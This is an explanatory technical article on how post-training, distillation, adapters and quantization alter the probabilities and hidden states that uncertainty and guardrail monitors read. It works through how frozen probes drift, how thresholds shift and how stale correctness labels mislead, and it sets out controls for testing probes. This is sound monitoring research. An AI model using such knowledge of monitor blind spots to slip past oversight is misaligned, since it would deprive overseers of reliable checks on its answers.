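# How Post-Training Changes the Internal Signals That Uncertainty Monitors Read

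## What an uncertainty monitor reads, and what post-training does to a model

An uncertainty monitor scores how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong, using the model's own probabilities or its internal activations. An automated system can use the score to decide whether to act on an answer, ask the user or stop. Every monitor depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and these change as the model is developed. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. A model that has been through only this phase is called a base model. Developers then train it further in several rounds, known together as post-training, and often compress the result before serving it to users.

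### From a question to an answer

A model given the question "What is the capital of Australia?" splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as having two steps. An attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, adds one vector to the token's running vector, and a feed-forward network adds another. The running vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer, and "activations" is the general word for these internal numbers.

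After the last layer, a final matrix called the output head turns the hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The model samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

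### Where each monitor takes its reading

The cheapest monitors work from the logits. Token entropy measures the spread of the distribution over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example it is 0.52 (with natural logarithms). If an update doubled all three logits, "Canberra" would still be the most likely answer, but its probability would rise to 98.0% and the entropy that the monitor reads would fall to 0.11.

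A second quantity from the same source is sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities over the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give it together with the usual correction for length. Take an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, and let $u_t$ be the probability that the model gave to token $y_t$ in view of the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$:

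$$P(y) = u_1 \times u_2 \times \cdots \times u_T, \qquad \text{normalised: } P(y)^{1/T}$$

Both quantities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer, yet they compete for probability. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, set out the calculation, which they take from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness in the sampling. A separate language model then checks the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. With $n_k$ of the $N$ answers in cluster $k$, the simplest version is

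$$H_{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \log \frac{n_k}{N}$$

If seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean the same city, it is zero, even if that city is Sydney, so semantic entropy cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. Kossen and colleagues estimate that the sampling also adds five to ten times the computation needed for a single answer.

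Probes take their reading earlier, from the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a model's activations. For a hidden state $x$ its score is

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled examples. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability, for instance the probability that the answer is wrong. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a given state lies along it.

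### Where the probes came from

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early and influential classifier of this kind. They fed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, to two models with about seven billion weights each, and recorded the hidden states. Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. On the model OPT-6.7b, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy with hidden states from layer 20 of 32, and 64% with those from the last layer. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge a statement, its accuracy was about 54%, little better than chance. They also explained that sentence probability is a weak substitute because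 it depends heavily on how long the sentence is and how common its words are.

A probe like this needs labels for what is true. Kossen and colleagues avoided this by training linear probes to predict semantic entropy, which can be computed from the model's own samples. For each question, they recorded one hidden state, sampled ten answers and computed the semantic entropy. They then split the entropy values into high and low and fitted a logistic regression. The trained probe needs only a single pass through the model, and it works even on the last token of the question, before the model answers. On short answers to kinds of question absent from the training data, these probes scored 7.7 to 10.5 points of AUROC (a measure of ranking explained below) higher than probes trained directly on correctness, depending on the model. They scored lower than full semantic entropy, which takes ten times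 as much compute.

More elaborate designs have improved on simple probes less than one might expect. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input to a probe, including hidden states, output probabilities and attention patterns, on seven question sets. Simple linear probes on raw hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat when training and test questions came from the same source, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were often enough. When the test questions came from a different source, performance dropped and the simple probes lost much of their lead. A probe can therefore fail because the questions have changed, even if the model has not, so when a probe gets worse after an update, the update may not be the cause.

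### How to tell whether a monitor works

A monitor can be good at two separate things. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

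$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A bin that holds a fifth of the answers, with average confidence of 90% and accuracy of 70%, adds 0.04 to the total. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense caution that the result depends on how researchers draw the bins, a choice they rarely justify.

The other property is ranking, measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an uncertainty monitor, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A model can have a perfect ECE and still rank answers no better than chance. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence is the same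 for correct and wrong answers.

In use, a monitor also needs an alarm threshold $T$, and it flags any answer whose score reaches $T$. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, and an operator normally picks $T$ to keep that rate tolerable. AUROC does not depend on $T$. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the consequence for probes that flag harmful prompts, and the same logic applies to wrong answers. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC do not change, but the monitor now flags harmless cases that used to score just below $T$.

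### What happens to a model after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model, written $\pi_\theta$ for weights $\theta$, to reproduce each response token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In SFT, only the tokens on the model's side of the conversation count toward the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, masked out user turns, system messages and tool output, which left 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens in the loss. The loss falls whenever the model puts more probability on the token in the example, whether or not pretraining gave it any basis for that token. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and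 after training and found that SFT left only 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that SFT also alters the output head considerably, which matters for entropy monitors because the output head produces the logits.

Preference training pushes the model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. The combination of SFT and, usually, preference training turns a base model into an instruct model, the kind that companies release for chat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model $r$ to the comparisons, and training then maximises

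$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which the best model is the reference model reweighted by reward:

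$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula matters to anyone who reads probabilities as confidence, because probabilities shift towards whatever earns reward, whether accuracy, tone or length. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one response earns half a point more reward than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that calibration often gets worse.

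Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the logarithm of a response's probability under the model in training, minus the same logarithm under the reference model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr)$$

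which raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the general form of the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The tasks typically include mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program can confirm were followed (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, which the check passes or fails. With a pass/fail reward, a lucky guess receives as much as a sound derivation, and the model's confidence in its answer has no effect on the reward. Some versions also drop the KL penalty. The final training stage of the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, used about 105,000 prompts and no penalty (*Where does output diversity collapse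 in post-training?*, 2026).

RLVR appears to change far fewer weights than SFT. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. In one line of models built on Qwen3-8B, SFT left 0.6% unchanged and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported 68.5% to 96% for a group of methods that included DPO. Such training could still affect a monitor. Models commonly store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register very small changes, and when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. Mukherjee and colleagues also found changes in nearly every weight matrix at similar density, whereas *Sparsity Curse* places most of them in the intermediate layers. Both accounts include changes in the layers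 that probes commonly read.

The order of these stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and others that go straight from pretraining to RLVR. Rufus-Air's training has eight stages and ends with RLHF, after six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, code, instructions and tool use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that developers of reasoning models often skip preference tuning. A version number is therefore a poor guide to how a model was trained, and one new release may combine several kinds of training.

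Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. Only the student's weights change. In the older form the teacher writes responses and the student learns from them by ordinary SFT. In on-policy distillation, which Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trace through the recipes for Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, the student writes the response itself and training pulls its next-token distribution $p_t$ towards the teacher's distribution $q_t$ at every step:

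$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right]$$

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that this direction of the divergence, the reverse KL, penalises the student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but not for leaving out plausible alternatives, so the student tends to concentrate on one likely answer. The forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, penalises the student for missing anything to which the teacher assigns high probability, so the student spreads its probability more widely. Both train the student to match the teacher's distribution, and the teacher's confidence may not suit what the student can answer.

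Smaller updates come later, often from the company that deploys the model and not from the one that trained it. An adapter of the LoRA type leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction on top:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Their product $BA$ can still change every entry of $W$. Developers can train the adapter on any objective, and most often use SFT on a narrow task. They can keep the adapter separate at run time or merge it into $W$.

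Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, without teaching it new behaviour. The simplest scheme rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing $s$, so that $\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$. Four bits allow 16 distinct values. The aim is a model that needs fewer computing resources but behaves as much like the original as possible. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested the common formats: INT8 and NF4, which use eight and four bits; GPTQ and AWQ, which compress only weights; and W8A8, which also rounds activations. It also included QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

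### One monitor, two sets of weights

After any of these updates, the owner of a monitor has a probe whose $w$ and $b$ were fitted to the hidden states of a model that has since been replaced. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that operators often train a monitor once and keep it fixed through later updates. Duan defines an update as a change in weights or numerical precision that keeps the architecture and the tokenizer interface. The new hidden state therefore has the same length as the old one, and the frozen probe's dot product still returns a number without an error message. But that number may no longer mean the same thing, so a frozen probe can go stale. The alternative is a refitted probe, trained on the new model's activations, which normally requires new training data.

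Entropy monitors have no $w$ to go out of date, but they do have a threshold, which was chosen using the old model's scores. Shire and Kim describe how this goes wrong: a deployer sets the threshold once to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and still assumes that rate holds after a release they did not schedule replaces the model.

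## What to measure before and after an update

When a monitor starts flagging too many good answers or missing bad ones, any of four failures may be the cause. They can look alike in use but need different repairs.

In erasure, the update has removed the information the probe used, so a new probe cannot find it either. In drift, the information is still in the activations but lies along a different direction, so the old weight vector misreads it. In a score shift, the monitor still ranks answers as well as before, but its scores have all moved up or down relative to the threshold. Lastly, the model may now get some questions right that it used to get wrong, and vice versa, so the old correctness labels no longer apply.

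After an update, the monitor's owner first grades the new model's answers, because every other measurement depends on those labels. The owner then computes the frozen probe's AUROC on those answers. If the AUROC is as high as before, the owner checks whether the false-alarm rate at the old threshold has changed. If the AUROC has fallen, the owner refits the probe on some of the new answers and tests it on the rest. If the refitted probe works, the signal has drifted, but if it also fails, that suggests erasure.

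Only uncertainty monitors and closely related monitors have to account for an update changing which questions the model gets wrong. Duan tested probes for harmful requests, private information and similar properties, and could reuse the same labelled prompts after every update because a harmful prompt stays harmful however the model changes. Whether a model is wrong about "What is the capital of Australia?" depends on its answer, which may change in the next version.

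### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with mean −1 for correct answers and +1 for wrong answers, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The score of a random wrong answer minus that of a random correct one then has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of 0.645 gives a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 64% of wrong answers.

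Now let an update turn the line between the two class means by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe, about its midpoint. If the noise is equal in all directions, the frozen probe picks up only the part of the separation that still lies along its weight vector, which is $2\cos\theta$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 0.89 at 30 degrees, 0.76 at 60 degrees and 0.5, or chance, at 90 degrees. A refitted probe points along the new line and returns to 0.92. The table compares these cases with the other failures, with the frozen probe's threshold held at 0.645.

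| What the update did | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | False alarms | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| Turned the direction by 30° | 0.89 | 0.92 | 7% | 59% |
| Turned the direction by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 13% | 44% |
| Halved the distance between the classes | 0.76 | 0.76 | 13% | 44% |
| Raised every score by 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |
| Changed which answers are wrong, with old labels still in use | 0.75 | 0.75 | 22% | 56% |

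The frozen probe gives identical results for a 60-degree turn and a halved distance between the classes, and only the refit distinguishes them. Raising every score by 1 leaves AUROC unchanged but increases the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 26%. If every score fell by 1 instead, false alarms would almost disappear, but the monitor would catch only 26% of wrong answers. Users are less likely to report that failure because they don't notice missing alarms.

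The monitor in the last row works as well as it did before the update, with an AUROC of 0.92 against the new model's real mistakes and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It scores badly because the owner graded it with labels from the old model. Those bad scores are calculated from the flip rates of a real update described below, assuming that the flips are random. The refitted probe learns from the same outdated labels, so it looks as bad as the frozen one, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the update had erased the information.

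Two normal distributions with different means are a reasonable first approximation of real activations. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied three models with about seven billion weights each and found that the hallucination signal was mostly a single difference in means. When they removed the direction of that difference, detection fell to chance. Their matched pairs of examples are cleaner than ordinary traffic.

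Equal noise in all directions is a less safe assumption. For a mean difference $\delta$ and noise covariance $\Sigma$, the AUROC of a probe with weights $w$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

so a good probe avoids noisy directions even where the class means differ along them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found an angle of 63 degrees between the line joining the class means and the direction of a trained probe, on the same activations of the same model (the task was to tell refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B). A large angle between two directions therefore does not prove that a monitor has failed, and the owner still has to measure AUROC.

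### What a refitted probe can prove

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning on code. The probes used the hidden state to identify which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to a given item; they did not predict errors. Over the training run, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for the frozen probe and to 79.2% for probes refitted at each checkpoint.

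The gap shows that the old probe fits later checkpoints less well, but Ravulapalli and Chadha reject using it to attribute 7.8 of the 15 lost points to drift and the other 7.2 to erasure. A refitted probe can also fail because it had too few labels, because the information moved to another layer, or because a linear probe can no longer recover it. A successful refit is therefore good evidence of drift, while a failed one is only a reason to try more labels and nearby layers before concluding that the information is gone. Drift was the usual case in Duan's safety monitors, where retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC across 42 checks.

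### Answers that change between right and wrong

*Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, supplied the standard terms. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains that the total flip rate is the sum of the two rates, while the change in accuracy is their difference, so accuracy alone hides flips that cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that the two kinds roughly balance when developers quantize a model.

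Even a minor release can change whether many answers are correct. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive instruct models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 got 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong. About 259 other answers must have changed from wrong to right to keep the drop that small. In total, about 18% of the correctness labels recorded for Llama 3 would be wrong for Llama 3.1.

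Flip rates are not always comparable across papers, because the denominators differ. Sheng and Lu divide negative flips by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 29% here. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by the total number of questions, which would give 9%. By Sheng and Lu's measure, all five updates had rates between 25% and 29% on MMLU-Pro. Negative flips occur even when accuracy improves greatly. The step from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 35.6 points, but 32 of 657 formerly correct answers became wrong.

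Regrading only the questions on which the old model had low confidence would save work, but it catches negative flips more reliably on some benchmarks than on others. Low confidence predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.55 to 0.70 on the harder MATH problems, where regrading this way would miss many flips. Because real flips are related to confidence, they are not random, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. Outdated labels may therefore do more or less damage than the example's last row suggests.

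Sheng and Lu also ran both versions of a model over the same fixed text, which suits probes that read finished answers. If the owner replays the old model's answers through the new model, the text and its labels stay the same, so any fall in AUROC must come from changes in the activations. Replay works cleanly only if both versions tokenize text the same way. It also tests the monitor on answers the new model might never write, so the final measurement still has to use newly graded answers from the new model.

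### What to hold fixed

Comparing a model before and after an update is informative only if nothing else changes. Duan scored every version of a model on the same held-out prompts, at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt and at the same six layers. A new release may change the chat template, which surrounds each message with marker tokens, so a probe that reads the last token of the prompt may then read a different marker.

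Token position also affects how much AUROC a probe loses. In a subset of Duan's tests, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Layer depth has a large effect on AUROC too. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent but false or unsupported statements. On one benchmark, AUROC rose from 0.74 for a layer at 20% of the network's depth to 0.90 for one at 85%. The owner should choose the layer on separate data before the comparison, because Kazei warns that picking the best of 29 layers afterward produces a small apparent gain even when there is no signal. Numerical precision matters as well, since each probe is specific to one model, one layer and one precision, according to *Grounding Probes* (2026).

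Decoding settings include the sampling temperature, the length limit and any separate reasoning mode. Sheng and Lu always took the most probable token, so a flip could not come from random sampling, and they switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They excluded answers that hit the length limit, which the grader would have marked wrong. This matters if the new model writes longer answers, because the same limit cuts off more of them.

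The grader must also stay the same. Kazei used Qwen3-1.7B to grade its own answers, which is reasonable in a study of one fixed model, but in an update test self-grading would change the grader along with the model. Kazei's grader usefully separated correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, and its refusals had high token probabilities. A grader that counts refusals as errors would record them as confident mistakes, so an update that made the model refuse more often would seem to make an entropy monitor worse.

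### How features, prompts and labels change the result

Srey and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by varying them one at a time. For the comparison of probe inputs described earlier, they took about 1,000 questions from each question set, collected answers from five models, and trained each probe on 80% of the answers.

The test questions should keep the same format before and after the update, because a change of format can change which probe works best. When training and test questions came from the same set, a probe on hidden states averaged over all tokens and layers had a mean AUROC of 0.83, and a probe on average token entropy alone had 0.58. When the test questions had a different format from the training questions, such as multiple choice instead of short answers, the hidden-state probe scored 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. A probe on the share of attention that falls on the prompt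 rather than the answer scored 0.55, although it had scored 0.82 on new question sets in the training format. The best probe, at 0.75, combined token entropy with the spread of the hidden states across layers.

For some inputs that consist of a single number, probes trained on different question sets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a sign of such a reversal, and means that the information is present but the monitor ranks the answers in the wrong direction.

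Srey and colleagues found that the prompt also affected probe performance. They asked models for the answer alone, one sentence of reasoning first, or full step-by-step reasoning. On two multiple-choice sets, the single sentence generally produced the weakest probes, even though the models were no less accurate. Full reasoning recovered part of the loss, and its probes occasionally matched those for direct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes. There is no consistent pattern across these tasks, but an update that makes a model explain itself more may change a probe's performance even if users' prompts stay the same.

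To compare graders, a person checked 100 answers from each of three question sets. On science questions, a common word-overlap score called ROUGE-L agreed with the person on 55% of answers, and a language model acting as judge agreed on 94%. On trivia, the figures were 85% and 98%. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. Word overlap is especially risky across an update because a new model may phrase correct answers differently and be marked down for it. Judges can also fail. In a sample of claims about books, one judge marked every claim as true. A sample of grades is worth checking by hand after each update.

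### Why every test needs a text-only control

A probe can reach a high AUROC without reading the model's uncertainty, because it may have learned which questions are hard or what wrong answers look like in a particular test set. A text-only control predicts the same labels without access to the model, so it measures how well such clues predict the labels on their own.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu applied such a control in May 2026, in a comparison of 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the model reads a supplied answer instead of writing its own, and the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The control compared the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. Without reading any activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark. It scored 0.89 on legal questions,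 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

DRIFT, the paper's own probe, reads the differences between hidden states at several layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. An owner who validated the monitor on the supplied answers would have greatly overestimated how well it would work in service.

This control uses the reference answer, which no monitor has in deployment, so it tests the benchmark and is not a rival monitor. A high score for the control also doesn't mean that every probe takes the same shortcut, since a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. On HaluBench, where the study treats the answers as freely written, that classifier and DRIFT both reached 0.91. The study lists the control there at 0.77 in its main results and about 0.50 in a diagram,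 so the probes' margin over it is either 0.14 or about 0.41. The study also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, but its results list one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Most of the methods were still close to chance there.

The answer to this question varies in tests with other controls. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested a probe that seemed to check answers against long financial documents. When the model saw only the answer, with no question or document, the probe kept 80.6% of its above-baseline performance. By contrast, in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), probes that predict when a safety classifier is wrong beat a control based on short word sequences in all six comparisons. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier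 had missed, while the control caught between 7% and 56%.

Kazei's controls are closer to what the owner of an uncertainty monitor needs, because they use only information available before the model answers, such as the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On Kazei's set of 784 questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points over the best control, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on two public question sets, the gain was 21 to 25 points. Two probes with similar raw scores can therefore differ greatly in how much information they get from the model.

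An update can change this balance without changing the total. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47.3% of questions about events before its training data ended and 19.5% of questions about later events. From the underlying counts, we can calculate that a monitor that used only which side of that date a question fell on would have an AUROC of 0.66, with refusals counted as errors. If a new model's mistakes are more concentrated on recent events, a refitted probe can keep its old AUROC by recognising dates, even though the model's own uncertainty has become harder to read. The text-only control's score would rise at the same time, showing that the probe was relying more on dates.

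### Shuffled labels

A second control keeps the activations but shuffles the labels. In the simplest form, the owner trains and tests a probe on randomly shuffled labels, and its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUROC means that the procedure is flawed, for instance because the same question appears in both the training and test data. For their highest scores, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a variant that takes less compute. They kept the trained probe and shuffled only the test labels, 30 times, which checks the scoring but not the training.

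A full shuffle also breaks any link between the labels and the type of question, so it cannot reveal a probe that has learned only question types. Shuffling labels only within each type preserves that link and can reveal such a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar restricted shuffle, adapted from a method that Hewitt and Liang published in 2019. Its probes predicted success from hidden states at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and success rates varied by position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe could still learn each position's success rate but nothing about individual questions. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

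The owner of an uncertainty monitor can train a control probe on correctness labels shuffled within each topic or question format. Suppose the refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.80 both before and after an update, while the control probe, tested against the real labels, rises from 0.60 to 0.78. The monitor has then lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a topic, even though its AUROC is unchanged.

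## What instruction tuning and preference training do to token probabilities

Base models tend to be well calibrated, while instruct models usually assign their answers more probability than their accuracy justifies. Most of this difference comes from the training objectives. A probability threshold that suited a base model, or an earlier instruct model, can therefore let many more wrong answers through after an update.

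### Why next-token training tends to produce calibration

Take a set of questions on which a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. Treat all the other answers as one alternative. If the model's confidence is $c$, its average loss on these questions under next-token training is

$$L(c) = -0.6\log c - 0.4\log(1-c)$$

The loss is 0.696 at a confidence of 0.7 and falls to its minimum of 0.673 at 0.6, the rate of correct answers. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the model's confidence to that rate. Extreme overconfidence raises the loss much more, to 1.85 at a confidence of 0.99.

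This argument covers multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token. In free text, the probability of an answer is spread over many wordings, and next-token training never scores meaning directly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how calibration can still arise in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and take the share of the largest group as the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time among questions with 70% semantic confidence.

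Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a family of small adjustments to the model. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. The factor may depend only on the model's semantic confidence. In the example above, a $\tau$ of −0.44 would lower the top answer's probability from 70% to 60%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

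They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. A language model has to apply the factor token by token, starting with the first, so it must estimate which meaning its answer will have before it writes anything. Under the theory, a model trained on next-token loss should therefore be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings. It does not need to know which answer is right. The questions must also resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions. They fully prove only the link between calibration and loss, and support the other steps with experiments and proofs of weaker statements.

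One experiment tested the condition directly by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict each model's own final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. It covered one-word answers, full sentences and step-by-step reasoning, for 15 cases in total. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter predicted well. The adapter predicted badly, and calibration was poor, when the model reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

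### What the theory predicts for each kind of model

Three predictions follow. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR may not be, because those methods do not minimise next-token loss. Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model, because the model cannot predict its answer before working through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and four sets of mathematics and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion weights, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Calibration error varied greatly with answer style. For the instruct model Qwen3-32B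 on competition-level mathematics, a smoothed version of ECE ranged from 0.077 to 0.924 across the three styles.

Reasoning made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. A monitor that reads this kind of confidence would raise many false alarms.

The comparison closest to a real update followed one family of models through training: the Mistral-7B base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this because SFT keeps the next-token objective and DPO replaces it. However, this is only one family, and the theory removes the reason to expect good calibration after preference training but does not rule it out.

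### How a reward changes the probabilities

Suppose raters like one answer to a question 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time, and each approval earns a reward of 1. A model that gives the first answer with probability $c$ and the second otherwise earns $0.6c + 0.4(1-c)$ on average. This is highest at $c = 1$, so reward alone pushes the model to put all its probability on the first answer, whereas next-token loss on text with the same 60/40 split would be lowest at $c = 0.6$.

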